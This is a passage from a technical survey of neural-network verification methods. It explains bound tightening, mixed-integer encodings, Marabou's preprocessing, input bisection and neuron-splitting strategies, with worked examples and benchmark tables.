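MaxLin and Ti-Lin always have the same value at the centre, as their formulas show, so they are equally tight by the volume criterion. MaxLin is loose at the low end of the ranges, while Ti-Lin is loose at the high end.

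Volume also fails to predict how tight the final bound is in the worked example. For p and q in [−2, 2], MaxLin's formula reduces to the constant 2 and Ti-Lin's to p + q + 2, and both give an upper bound of 3 on m − x1. The mixture 0.5p + 0.5q + 2 has the same volume as these two but gives an upper bound of 2.

### Results on image networks

Xiao and colleagues designed MaxLin for a max-pooling layer that directly follows a ReLU layer. They prove that if the verifier bounds each ReLU by the sloping upper line of the triangle, MaxLin's upper bound minimizes the volume for the two layers together. They measure tightness by a radius, the largest change to an image for which the verifier can still prove that the label stays the same. MaxLin increased this radius by up to 62% over DeepPoly, up to 40% over 3DCertify and up to 49% over Ti-Lin. It was also up to five times faster than 3DCertify,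 a tool built on DeepPoly that tries every candidate plane for the upper bound and keeps the best.

The Ti-Lin experiments instead use certified accuracy, the share of test images that the verifier proves robust to changes of a fixed size. Xiao and colleagues added their formulas to DeepPoly and compared this version with the original DeepPoly and with 3DCertify on 18 networks. The last column below gives the share of images on which an attack found no counterexample, which is an upper limit on certified accuracy for any sound verifier.

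| Network | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | Ti-Lin | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 layers | 38.4% | 70.7% | 77.8% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 78.8% | 85.9% | 85.9% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 68.8% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 85.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 100.0% |

Ti-Lin beat 3DCertify on 14 of the 18 networks and tied on the other four. On the 8-layer MNIST network, where it gained most, it took an average of 42 seconds per image, against 77 for 3DCertify and 30 for DeepPoly. Changing only the rule for max doubled what DeepPoly could prove on that network, so DeepPoly's constant upper bound had been a serious weakness.

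Ti-Lin also did better than MaxLin when Xiao and colleagues put both into α,β-CROWN, although MaxLin had won the 2024 comparison. α,β-CROWN is a verifier that optimizes its slopes and splits undecided ReLUs, and the splitting was allowed up to an hour. On the 6-layer CIFAR-10 network, α,β-CROWN's own rule for max verified 7.1% of the images, MaxLin 57.1% and Ti-Lin 85.7%. Ti-Lin's lead over MaxLin there amounts to four images, because the network had only 14 test images. Across the 13 networks in this test, Ti-Lin verified more images than MaxLin on nine and the same number on four, including two where neither verified any.

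Xiao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the splits. MaxLin's proof assumes the sloping line for each ReLU, but a split replaces that line with the exact value. They regard the two formulas as complementary and also tested a hybrid that chooses between them based on how the verifier has bounded the preceding ReLUs.

Rewriting max through ReLUs did much worse in their tests, which ran the rewritten networks in ERAN, a verifier that bounds groups of ReLUs jointly. On one MNIST network, at the smallest input change they tried, ERAN verified none of the images after the rewrite, compared with 65% when it used Ti-Lin. The rewrite had turned each 2 × 2 pooling layer into three layers of ReLUs, so this is consistent with the way errors add up in the four-input example. The exact result for m − x1 is therefore weak evidence about rewriting whole pooling layers.

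### Exact mixed-integer formulations

The worked example was exact because the verifier took into account how p and q depend on the same inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2020) uses this information systematically by treating a max and the weighted sums that feed it as one function over the box of the previous layer's values.

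Anderson and colleagues' formulations, like the mixed-integer encoding from 2017, use 0-or-1 variables to select the largest input, and the solver begins with a relaxation that allows fractional values. They call a formulation sharp if this relaxation, projected onto the inputs and output, is the tightest convex region that contains the function's graph. They call a sharp formulation ideal if the selecting variables are also 0 or 1 at every corner of the relaxation, which is not true of all sharp formulations.

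For m = max(x1 + x2, x1 − x2) with both inputs in [−1, 1], the tightest region is

- m ≥ x1 + x2
- m ≥ x1 − x2
- m ≤ x1 + 1

These inequalities give exactly [0, 1] for m − x1 before the solver chooses which input is larger. The usual encoding uses only the numerical ranges of the weighted sums and is not sharp. Anderson and colleagues show this for a single ReLU, y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), with both inputs in [0, 1]. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 the output is 0, but the usual relaxation allows 0.25. The inequality y ≤ 0.5·x2 is valid on the whole box and removes this error. They also show that the error of the usual relaxation can be arbitrarily large, even with a fixed number of inputs.

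The drawback is that the number of inequalities for a ReLU over a box grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a solver can't list them all. Anderson and colleagues instead give a procedure that takes the solver's current solution and finds an inequality that solution violates, if there is one. The solver then adds only the inequalities it needs. For a ReLU, the procedure takes time proportional to the number of inputs. For a max of several weighted sums, they give a sharp formulation and a search that takes time proportional to the number of inputs times the number of sums.

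On verification problems for MNIST networks, a few rounds of such additions cut Gurobi's solving time by orders of magnitude. The formulation is still exact only for one neuron at a time. In deeper layers, the box bounding the previous layer's values does not capture how they depend on each other, so the relaxation of the whole network remains loose.

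## Preprocessing and reasoning over the whole network

Marabou tightens bounds both before and during the search. Before the search, it rewrites the query into a smaller one with the same answer. During the search, it recomputes bounds in every branch, because each split adds information that holds only in that branch.

### Before the search

Marabou 2.0 puts every query through several passes, which Wu and colleagues describe in this order:

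1. The program adds auxiliary variables and linear constraints for each ReLU, max or other piecewise-linear constraint. This pass is new in version 2.0.
2. It applies the single-constraint rules to all the constraints, again and again, because a new bound from one constraint may tighten another. The first version did this too, but the pass could dominate the running time. A better data structure made it about 60 times faster in version 2.0.
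3. When the bounds leave only one linear piece of a ReLU or max constraint, the program removes the constraint and keeps the linear piece. This happens during the tightening.
4. It merges variables that it has found to be equal and removes variables that have become constants.

A query from the tutorial by Isac (2026), in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, shows how much these passes can remove. The network has two inputs and three ReLUs:

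- b1 = x1 − x2 and f1 = ReLU(b1)
- b2 = −2·f1 and f2 = ReLU(b2)
- b3 = f1 and f3 = ReLU(b3)
- y = f2 + 2·f3

Both inputs lie in [1, 2], and the query is whether y can be −1. The bounds put b1 in [−1, 1], so the first ReLU is undecided and f1 lies in [0, 1]. Since b2 is never positive, the second ReLU is inactive and f2 = 0. Since b3 is never negative, the third ReLU is active and f3 = b3. The output therefore lies in [0, 2] and can't be −1, so the query is UNSAT and no search is needed.

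Suppose the query requires y = 1 instead. Since f2 = 0, f3 must be 0.5, and so must b3 and f1. Because f1 is positive, the first ReLU is also active, so b1 = 0.5. No ReLU constraints are left. Isac's version of the query has twelve variables, including one auxiliary variable per ReLU. All except x1 and x2 are now constants, so the verifier only has to solve x1 − x2 = 0.5.

Marabou numbers its variables consecutively from 0, so removing some of them changes the numbers of others. The preprocessor keeps a map from the old numbers to the new ones. When the solver finds a solution, the program uses this map to report a value for every original variable, including those it merged or removed. The preprocessor can remove even an input, such as a pixel that the query holds fixed, but the counterexample still has to include it.

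### When to stop tightening

Repeated tightening may never finish. For example, if y = x/2 and x = y, with x in [0, 1], the first equation gives y ≤ 1/2, the second then gives x ≤ 1/2, the first then gives y ≤ 1/4, and so on. The bounds are all sound and approach the only solution, x = y = 0, but never reach it. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the upper bound would eventually round to 0, but only after halving more than a thousand times.

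Merging x and y would end this loop, but two ReLUs can produce the same loop without any equal variables. Suppose their pre-activations are x1 − 2·x2 and x1 − x2, with both inputs in [0, 1]. If the search makes the first ReLU active and the second inactive, then x2 ≤ x1/2 and x1 ≤ x2, so the upper bounds on x1 and x2 keep halving forever.

A verifier therefore needs a stopping rule, such as a minimum improvement or a maximum number of rounds. If it ignores improvements below 0.001, it stops at the tenth halving. Stopping early is always sound because every bound found so far is valid, but the verifier can miss a contradiction. If the query also required x ≥ 0.0001, the verifier would need four more halvings to find the conflict. Solving a linear program would reveal the conflict at once, because the solver handles both equations together.

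Grimstad and Andersson, in *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, use both kinds of stopping rule in a slower procedure. For networks that form part of a larger optimization problem, they tighten each neuron's bounds by solving linear programs over a relaxation of the whole network. They repeat this until the bounds no longer shrink significantly or they reach a maximum number of rounds. On ten small random networks, interval propagation left an average distance of 3.66 between the lower and upper bounds. One round of linear programs reduced this to 2.25, and further rounds reduced it only to 1.94.

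### Turning splits into bounds

In the first version of Marabou, a split could add equations to the problem, such as y = x1 for y = max(x1, x2). Version 2.0 avoids this by adding the auxiliary variables a1 = y − x1 and a2 = y − x2, both at least 0, once in its first preprocessing pass. A split then only sets an upper bound of 0 on a1 or a2. The bound a1 ≤ 0 is enough to express the case where x1 is the maximum. It forces a1 to be 0, so y = x1, and x1 ≥ x2 follows because a2 ≥ 0 means that y ≥ x2.

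A ReLU needs only one auxiliary variable, a = y − x. The active case is a ≤ 0, and the inactive case is y ≤ 0, which needs no extra variable because y is already at least 0.

Expressing a split as new bounds instead of new equations helps the simplex engine because equations are part of its tableau and bounds are not. Adding an equation forces the engine to recompute the tableau from scratch, and the program must also save a copy of the old tableau to restore when it undoes the split. A new bound leaves every row of the tableau valid. At worst, it puts a variable out of bounds, which ordinary simplex steps can repair. To undo the split, the program only has to restore the old bound.

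Wu and colleagues found that avoiding new equations cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. Median peak memory use over 745 queries also fell, from 604 MB in an early version of Marabou to 57 MB, although other changes between the versions may have contributed.

The tableau is larger from the start, but it no longer grows during the search. A max over n inputs adds n rows, and the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network add at most 300.

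The auxiliary variables also allow the ordinary rule for equations to eliminate cases. In the earlier example of a max constraint, x1 is in [1, 4], x2 is in [2, 3] and y ≥ 3.2. The equation a2 = y − x2 gives a2 ≥ 0.2, which contradicts the case a2 ≤ 0. Only the case a1 ≤ 0 remains, so y = x1.

### What the layers add

Reluplex did not record which neuron belonged to which layer. The first version of Marabou stored the network's layers and weights so that it could run symbolic bound propagation as well as constraint-level tightening.

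The example network shows the difference when there is no condition on the outputs to reason back from.

| Method | s | 3.5 − s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint-level tightening | [0, 4] | [−0.5, 3.5] | undecided |
| Symbolic pass with ReluVal's rule | [0, 4] | [−0.5, 3.5] | undecided |
| Symbolic pass with DeepPoly's lines | [0, 3] | [0.5, 3.5] | active |

More rounds of constraint-level tightening would not improve the bounds in the first row, because no single constraint implies a tighter one. The DeepPoly pass tightens them by combining several constraints.

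Constraint-level tightening is still useful because it can work backward from the outputs. Suppose the query is whether r can be 1.499 or less. The true minimum of r is 1.5, so the answer is no, but neither method alone proves this quickly.

- The DeepPoly pass only shows that r is at least 0.5, which doesn't exclude 1.499.
- Constraint-level tightening starts from s ≥ 2.001. Since neither h1 nor h2 exceeds 2, each must be at least 0.001. This limits x2 slightly, which lowers the upper bounds on h1 and h2 to 1.999, so each must now be at least 0.002. Each round gains another 0.001, and the contradiction appears only after about 1,000 rounds.

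When combined, the two methods need one step each. The first round of constraint-level tightening shows that h1 and h2 are both positive, so both ReLUs are active. A symbolic pass from these bounds then gives s = 2·x1, which is at most 2. This contradicts s ≥ 2.001, so the verifier returns UNSAT without splitting.

From its first version, Marabou started each symbolic pass from the latest bounds and phases that the search had found, and it passed any tighter bounds back to the search.

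### How version 2.0 finds the layers

Marabou 2.0 moved this work into a new component called the Network-level Reasoner. It stores the network as a graph of layers, each with its weights, its source layers and a map between neurons and variables.

The user doesn't have to supply the layers, because Marabou tries to infer them from the constraints. In the example network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 depend only on inputs, so they form the first layer. Their ReLUs come next, then s, then 3.5 − s and finally r. If the inference fails, Marabou runs the search without the Network-level Reasoner.

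Inferring the layers matters most for queries that don't come from a single network file. Wu and colleagues give two examples:

- Decima is a scheduler that uses a graph neural network to assign jobs to a computing cluster. Such a network is hard to write in the standard file format, so its users entered it as a list of constraints. Marabou recovered a layered structure from the list, including connections that skip layers.
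- To find out whether a robot can get stuck in a loop, researchers encoded several copies of its control network, one for each time step, and linked them with equations for the robot's movement. Marabou treated the whole chain as one long network from the first state to the last, so it could carry bounds across time steps.

The Network-level Reasoner offers seven analyses.

| Analysis | How it obtains bounds | External solver |
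|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | numerical ranges, layer by layer | no |
| Symbolic bound propagation | expressions of the inputs, as in Neurify | no |
| DeepPoly/CROWN | back-substitution; the default | no |
| Linear programming | optimizes each neuron over a relaxation | yes |
| Forward-backward analysis | passes bounds in both directions | yes |
| Mixed-integer programming | optimizes each neuron with 0-or-1 variables for phases | yes |
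| Iterative propagation | repeats the propagation of bounds | yes |

All except interval propagation can run in parallel. The readme of the *Marabou* repository recommends installing Gurobi for the best speed.

### Bounds that hold only in one branch

Preprocessing happens once, and its results hold for the whole query, so the preprocessor can permanently delete constraints and variables. The Network-level Reasoner runs whenever the search reaches a new state, for example after a split. Its results depend on the splits made so far, so the program must withdraw them when it undoes a split.

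If the last neuron of the example network is ReLU(2.5 − s) instead of ReLU(3.5 − s), DeepPoly's bound of s ≤ 3 no longer determines whether the neuron is active, so the verifier splits h1.

1. If h1 is inactive, s equals h2, which is at most 2. A new pass finds that the pre-activation is at least 0.5, so the last ReLU is active in this branch.
2. If h1 is active, s is at most 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. The maximum of this expression is still 3, so the last ReLU stays undecided. Only after another split, on h2, does the bound drop to 2.

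The last ReLU is active on the whole box, but the pass in the first branch proves this only for that branch. If Marabou kept the result after returning to the second branch, it would be using a result it had not proved there.

Version 2.0 makes this easier to manage by storing bounds and phases in data structures that restore their earlier contents when the search backtracks. Splits are also bounds, so the program restores them the same way.

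Not every verifier runs an analysis at every search state. Grimstad and Andersson compute their bounds once, before the search, because their procedures are slow. During the search, they rely on the tightening built into their mixed-integer solver, Gurobi.

### Bounds in mixed-integer encodings

Marabou 2.0 can also use Gurobi for the whole search. In this mode, Marabou preprocesses the query, runs its network-level analysis and then encodes the remaining problem as a mixed-integer program. Wu and colleagues included the mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own search can do well on different queries.

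A mixed-integer program represents the phase of a ReLU by a variable z that is 0 or 1. For y = ReLU(x) with x in [l, u], where l is negative and u is positive, the encoding is:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·z
- y ≤ x − l·(1 − z)

If z = 0, the third inequality gives y ≤ 0, so y = 0. The second then requires x ≤ 0, which is the inactive phase. The fourth becomes y ≤ x − l, which always holds because x is never below l. If z = 1, the fourth inequality gives y ≤ x, so y = x and x ≥ 0, which is the active phase. The third becomes y ≤ u, which always holds.

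The solver begins by allowing fractional values of z. A larger z raises the limit u·z and lowers the limit x − l·(1 − z), so y can be largest where the two are equal, at z = (x − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

which is the upper side of the triangle relaxation. The solver therefore starts from the same triangle as Planet, and looser bounds make the triangle larger.

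Several earlier encodings used one number M, the larger of −l and u, for both bounds. If x lies in [−1, 3], the relaxation with the correct bounds allows y to reach 0.75 at x = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0. Using −3 and 3 instead doubles this error to 1.5, and an arbitrary M of 100 raises it to 50. The encoding is still exact once every z is 0 or 1, but the solver has to fix more of the z variables before it can use the relaxation to rule anything out.

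If the bounds fix the phase, the encoding doesn't need z. In the example network, DeepPoly's bounds fix the phase of r, so the program has two z variables instead of the three it needs with interval bounds.

### Staged tightening in MIPVerify

MIPVerify, the tool presented in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, has two main ways to compute bounds before it calls the solver. Interval propagation is fast but gives loose bounds, while linear programming over a relaxation of all the earlier layers gives tighter bounds but is much slower. MIPVerify uses linear programming only on neurons where it could improve the encoding.

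For each ReLU, the program goes through the methods from fastest to slowest:

1. It computes an upper bound on the pre-activation. If this is at most 0, the ReLU is inactive and the program stops.
2. It computes a lower bound. If this is at least 0, the ReLU is active and the program stops.
3. Otherwise it moves on to the next method and keeps the tightest bounds found so far.

An inactive ReLU is encoded as y = 0 whether the upper bound on its pre-activation is −0.1 or −5, so tightening that bound further makes no difference. The program stops refining an input to a max constraint as soon as that input's upper bound falls below another input's lower bound. It never uses linear programming in the first layer, because interval propagation is already exact there.

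In the example network, interval propagation leaves h1, h2 and r undecided. The verifier does no further work on h1 and h2, but it solves two linear programs for r. The first leaves the upper bound at 3.5, and the second raises the lower bound from −0.5 to 0.5, which makes r active.

The paper measures how much each part contributes by switching off one part at a time. The test network classifies MNIST digits and has 4,804 ReLUs, and each pixel may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The times are averages per image, in seconds.

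| Version | Computing bounds | Solving | Total | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MIPVerify | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 0% |
| Linear programs without interval propagation first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 0% |
| Bounds computed for all possible images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 0.47% |
| One number M for both bounds | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 3% |

Staging the methods roughly halves the total time, but the quality of the bounds matters much more. The third version spends an initial 3,593 seconds computing bounds that hold for every possible image, then reuses them to save time on each image. But these bounds are so loose that solving takes about 700 times as long. In the last version, most of the extra time goes into computing the bounds, probably because loose triangles in early layers leave many more ReLUs undecided in later ones, and each of these needs its own linear programs.

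With the full method, about 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs were still undecided on an average image. For more than 95% of the images, the solver finished without branching on any binary variable. Another network with the same architecture but different training had 546 undecided ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. MIPVerify could also rule out fewer wrong labels in advance on this second network, so the number of undecided ReLUs is not the only difference between the two.

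### How long to spend on bounds

Mixed-integer programs that keep the exact ReLUs give even tighter bounds. In the worst case, the time to solve each program grows exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs. But the solver can stop at any time and still return a valid bound, which it tightens as it runs. For example, an upper bound on a neuron starts too high and gradually comes down.

Grimstad and Andersson measured whether tightening bounds before solving saves time overall. They trained networks to approximate quadratic functions and then minimized one network's output while holding another's at a fixed value. The table gives average times in seconds for five six-input problems, with a combined limit of 600 seconds for tightening and solving.

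| How they computed the bounds | Tightening | Solving | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.3 | 433 | 2 of 5 |
| Linear programs, one round | 3.2 | 390 | 2 of 5 |
| Linear programs, repeated | 14.4 | 292 | 3 of 5 |
| Mixed-integer programs, layers up to the neuron | 196 | 78 | 5 of 5 |
| Mixed-integer programs, whole network | 473 | 69 | 3 of 5 |

Each mixed-integer program had a one-second limit. Including the layers after the neuron took so long that too little time was left for solving. The order was different on problems with three inputs, where interval propagation was fastest, at about 0.5 seconds in total, while mixed-integer programs over the whole network took 37 seconds. The results cover only five problems of each size, but they suggest that slow tightening saves time only when the search would otherwise be long.

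The later layers matter only if a condition on the output can tighten bounds on earlier neurons. Grimstad and Andersson tested this by narrowing the allowed output of their ten random networks from [−1, 1] to exactly 0. With mixed-integer programs over the whole network, this condition shrank the average distance between the lower and upper bounds by 24%. With linear programs over the relaxed network, it shrank the distance by less than 2%, even when they were repeated. In the example network, a condition on r fixed the phases of two ReLUs at once, but in these larger networks the relaxation lost almost all of the tightening that the output condition made possible.

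## Refining loose bounds and checking the verdict

Even after slow tightening, the bounds may allow a violation that the network can't produce. Suppose again that the last neuron of the example network is ReLU(2.5 − s), and the query is whether its output can be 0, which requires s ≥ 2.5. The true maximum of s is 2, so the answer is no, but the single-neuron linear bounds only prove s ≤ 3. The verifier can then run the network on some inputs to look for a violation, cut the input box into smaller boxes, or split an undecided ReLU.

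### Sampling before splitting

Running the network on one input takes much less computation than bounding it over a box, so ReluVal looks for a violation before it splits anything. Wang and colleagues describe three steps for each box:

1. Compute the output range. If it satisfies the property, the box needs no more work.
2. Otherwise, run the network on a few points of the box, by default only its midpoint. If one of them violates the property, return it as a counterexample.
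3. Otherwise, bisect the box along one input and repeat the steps for both halves.

ReluVal reports a timeout if it reaches a preset number of iterations. In the example network, the midpoint (0, 0) gives s = 0, and no other point gives 2.5 either, so only a tighter bound can resolve the query.

A user can also let ReluVal continue after the first counterexample to find where a property fails. In one ACAS Xu test, the network was supposed to advise "strong right", and only the distance to the intruder varied, from 400 to 10,000 feet. ReluVal cut this range into 262,144 pieces and proved 163,915 of them safe. The network behaved correctly up to about 6,402 feet, and all the counterexamples lay beyond that.

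### Bisecting the input box

A smaller box narrows the pre-activation ranges, which fixes some ReLUs as active or inactive and shrinks the triangle relaxation of the others. The table shows how the upper bound on s changes when the verifier bisects x1 and keeps x2 in [−1, 1].

| Range of x1 | Upper expression for s | Upper bound on s |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| [−1, 0] | (2·x1 + 4)/3 | 4/3 |
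| [0, 1] | (4·x1 + 4)/3 | 8/3 |
| [0, 0.5] | 1.2·x1 + 1.2 | 1.8 |
| [0.5, 1] | 1.6·x1 + 0.8 | 2.4 |

The first bisection lowers the bound over the whole box from 3 to 8/3, the larger of the two halves' bounds. This is still above 2.5, so the verifier bisects [0, 1] and gets 2.4. Three boxes, [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], are enough to answer the query.

More bisections bring the bound closer to 2 but never to exactly 2. If the last piece of x1 has width w, the bound on that piece is 2 + 2w/(2 + w). Bisecting x2 as well doesn't help, because x1 − x2 takes both signs in any box around the corner (1, 1), however small, so the second ReLU is undecided and its upper line is too high.

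### Choosing which input to bisect

ReluVal bisects the input that could change the output most. For each input, it computes an interval that contains the derivative of the output with respect to that input everywhere in the box. It starts from the weights of the output layer and works backward. At each ReLU, it multiplies by 0 if the ReLU is inactive, by 1 if it is active and by the interval [0, 1] if it is undecided. It then multiplies the largest absolute value in each input's interval by the width of that input's range and bisects the input with the highest product.

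Both ReLUs in the example network are undecided, so the derivative of s is in [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2] with respect to x1 and in [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] with respect to x2. Each input has a range of width 2, so x1 scores 4 and x2 scores 2. Bisecting x1 gives a bound of 8/3 in one half and 4/3 in the other, where the query needs no more work. Bisecting x2 would give 8/3 in both halves.

ReluVal's toy steering network shows a larger difference. Its output, (2x + 3y) − (x + y), must stay below 20 for x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. The derivatives are 1 and 2, so the scores are 2 for x and 8 for y. Bisecting y lowers the upper bound from interval propagation from 22 to 20, while bisecting x lowers it only to 21. A bound of 20 doesn't prove the output stays below 20, but bisecting the upper half of y again lowers the bound to 19, which does.

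The formula in the ReluVal paper multiplies the width of an input's interval by the largest absolute value in the derivative's interval, but the pseudocode multiplies it by the upper end of the derivative's interval. A program that copied the pseudocode would give a negative score to an input with a derivative in [−5, −4], and would bisect that input last although the output depends strongly on it.

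### The monotonicity shortcut

Sometimes the derivatives make bisection unnecessary. If the derivative with respect to an input never changes sign in the box, the output either never falls or never rises as that input grows. The output's extremes then lie at the two ends of the input's range, so ReluVal replaces the range with its two endpoints.

This works for s in the example network, because its derivative with respect to x1 lies in [0, 2].

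- With x1 = 1, neither 1 + x2 nor 1 − x2 is ever negative. Both ReLUs are active and s = 2.
- With x1 = −1, neither pre-activation is ever positive. Both ReLUs are inactive and s = 0.

So the range of s is exactly [0, 2]. Two symbolic passes prove this even with ReluVal's constant bounds for undecided ReLUs, which gave only s ≤ 4 on the whole box.

The shortcut of testing only the two ends of the range can miss a violation that consists of several inequalities. If increasing x1 makes one inequality easier to satisfy and another harder, both may hold together only in the middle of the range. Applying the shortcut to one inequality at a time is still sound, and the property holds if any one of the inequalities can never be true.

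### How fast bisection converges

Wang and colleagues prove that cutting the box into smaller pieces reduces the overestimate as far as one likes. Let w(X) be the width of the box X, meaning its longest side. Let L be a number such that for every box Y inside X, the computed output range is at most L times as wide as Y. If the verifier cuts the range of every input into N equal parts, bounds each small box and combines the results, then

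excess width of the combined range ≤ 2L·w(X)/N.

Each small box has width w(X)/N, so its computed range has a width of at most L·w(X)/N. This range contains at least one true output, so it can extend past the true range by at most L·w(X)/N at either end. Adding the excess at both ends gives the factor 2.

For interval propagation, one valid L is the product of one number per layer, the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron of that layer. In the example network this gives 2 · 2 = 4 for s. Since w(X) = 2, the upper bound on s is at most 8/N too high. The formula guarantees a bound below 2.5 only when N is at least 17, or 17² = 289 boxes. The linear relaxation needed only three boxes, so the guarantee is a poor estimate of how many are needed in practice. In deep networks, L is a product of many factors and can be very large.

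Splitting each of d inputs into N parts gives N^d small boxes. The formula printed in the ReluVal paper combines only the N boxes along a diagonal, which don't cover the whole input box. Even with the guarantee, bisection can fail to decide a query. If the true maximum lies exactly on the threshold, any remaining overestimate leaves the query undecided.

### Why input splitting fails on images

Halving the range of every input once gives 2^5 = 32 boxes for ACAS Xu and 2^784, or about 10^236, for an MNIST image. A verifier can choose to bisect only the inputs with the most effect, but in an image many pixels each have a small effect. If all inputs contribute equally to the width of a linear expression, bisecting one of five removes 10% of the width, while bisecting one of 784 removes about 0.06%.

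The number of undecided ReLUs depends on the network and the size of the box, not directly on the number of inputs. MIPVerify left about 121 of 4,804 ReLUs undecided on an average MNIST image. A verifier cannot check all 2^121 cases, but each split removes one neuron's entire relaxation error, and a few well-chosen splits may be enough.

### Neurify's neuron splits

Neurify uses the same kind of backward pass as ReluVal to compute how strongly each undecided ReLU can affect the output, then splits the one with the largest gradient. It gives a linear solver two problems, one for each phase of that ReLU. Each problem contains the input limits, the violation condition written in terms of the symbolic output bounds, and the sign of the chosen ReLU's pre-activation.

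If neither problem has a solution, the property holds. If the solver finds a solution, Neurify runs the network on it, because the relaxation may allow outputs that the network can't produce. If the network's output violates the property, the search ends. Otherwise, Neurify splits another neuron.

For the query s ≥ 2.5, the solver may first propose (1, 0), where the bound x1 + 2 reaches 3. This is a false alarm because the network gives s = 2 there. As in Marabou's search on the same query, splitting h1 settles the branch where h1 is inactive but leaves the bound at 3 where h1 is active. In the active branch, the solver may then propose (1, 1), another false alarm because the network again gives s = 2. Splitting h2 in that branch answers the query.

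In the four combinations of phases, s equals 2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 0, so its exact maximum is 2. Unlike bisection, splitting neurons always reaches the exact bound eventually. Wang and colleagues prove that splitting all n undecided ReLUs leaves up to 2^n cases with no relaxation error. But in the example, the first bisection lowered the bound over the whole box, while the first neuron split did not.

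In deeper layers, a pre-activation has separate lower and upper expressions, L and U, and the verifier must use the right one for each sign condition. An inactive ReLU implies L ≤ 0, and an active one implies U ≥ 0. If the verifier required U ≤ 0 in the inactive case, it could exclude inputs on which the ReLU is inactive, possibly including a counterexample.

### Divide and conquer in Marabou

The first version of Marabou also had a divide-and-conquer mode, which first ran the solver with a short time limit. If the solver didn't finish, Marabou split the query into simpler ones and solved these separately. Easy parts therefore finished early, and Marabou divided only the hard parts again.

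This first version partitioned the input box. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) added a second strategy, which fixes the phases of chosen neurons. Marabou 2.0, by Wu and colleagues, partitions the input box by default only if the network has at most ten inputs. Otherwise it splits on ReLU, max or other piecewise-linear constraints.

The sub-queries are independent, so several processors can work on them at once. However, some sub-queries can be much harder than others. In ReluVal's tests, most processors often sat idle while a few worked through the deepest parts of the search, until its developers made it move unfinished boxes to idle processors. Marabou 2.0 also spreads the work by repartitioning hard sub-queries. It has a portfolio mode too, in which every processor tries the same query with a different random seed.

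### Branching methods since 2024

Leading verifiers now use branch and bound, computing bounds for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor and splitting those that remain unresolved. Recent work has improved how they choose which neuron to split next and how they use information from finished cases.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, choose the neuron by looking at the point where the proof fails. The verifier has a linear lower bound on the margin by which the property holds. This bound is lowest when each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit and every other input is at its lower limit. If the network doesn't violate the property at this point, the relaxation is too loose there.

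Their method then scores each undecided ReLU by the distance between its upper line and its true output at this point, multiplied by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the bound. It counts only neurons for which the bound uses the upper line. The verifier can tighten the lower line without a split by adjusting its slope.

For example, take two neurons with equal coefficients and pre-activations in [−2, 18] and [−4, 4]. A rule that picks the widest range would split the first. But if their pre-activations at the failing point are 8 and 0, the upper lines are too high by 1 and 2, so splitting the second removes twice as much error.

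Li and colleagues tested the method in α,β-CROWN against BaBSR, an established rule that estimates how much each split would improve the bound. They used networks that classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

| Network | Rule | Mean branches | Median branches | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | BaBSR | 1,699 | 1 | 9.80 s |
| Deep | new rule | 8 | 0 | 7.07 s |
| Wide | BaBSR | 33,533 | 5 | 25.18 s |
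| Wide | new rule | 52,884 | 4 | 30.90 s |

The drop from 1,699 branches to 8 comes from a small number of hard queries, since half of the queries needed at most one branch even with BaBSR. On the Wide network, the new rule did slightly better on the typical query but much worse on a few, and the share of queries that timed out rose from 3% to 4%.

Using the failing point also explains little of the gain on the Deep network. When Li and colleagues measured the gaps at the centre of the box instead, the mean rose only from 8 branches to 11. Counting errors in the lower lines as well raised the mean much more, from 9 branches to 976 on the queries that both versions solved.

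*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) describes how to reuse information from finished cases. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for all inputs on which two ReLUs are both inactive. If z1 and z2 are the ReLUs' phase variables, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive, any counterexample must satisfy z1 + z2 ≥ 1. The verifier can add this inequality to every open case. This resembles the conflict analysis in Planet and Reluplex, but the inequality also tightens the linear relaxation while the phases are still undecided.

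Such an inequality is often useless within a single search tree, because the other branches have already fixed one of the two ReLUs as active. The method therefore removes some of the splits from a finished case and checks whether the proof still holds. If it does, the inequality involves fewer neurons and rules out more cases. The method also starts with several shallow search trees that split different neurons, so that an inequality from one tree can help in another.

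Adding these inequalities to the branch-and-bound method β-CROWN raised the number of verified queries from 119 to 125 on one benchmark and from 135 to 140 on another, both made up of image networks with 14 to 32 million parameters. At most 168 queries could have been verified on the first benchmark and 157 on the second, which leaves many open on the first.

### Running every counterexample

The user should run the original network on any counterexample, whatever method produced it, and check the output against the property. This takes one evaluation of the network and catches errors from the relaxation, rounding and the conversion of the network into constraints.

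Reluplex gave false counterexamples for two of the ACAS Xu networks, which Wang and colleagues label 4_2 and 5_3. The property concerned a distant intruder much slower than the aircraft, and neither network has a real counterexample to it. Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to rounding in Reluplex and excluded both networks from their comparison. Running the networks on the reported inputs would have exposed the errors but not proved the property, because Reluplex had stopped its search too early.

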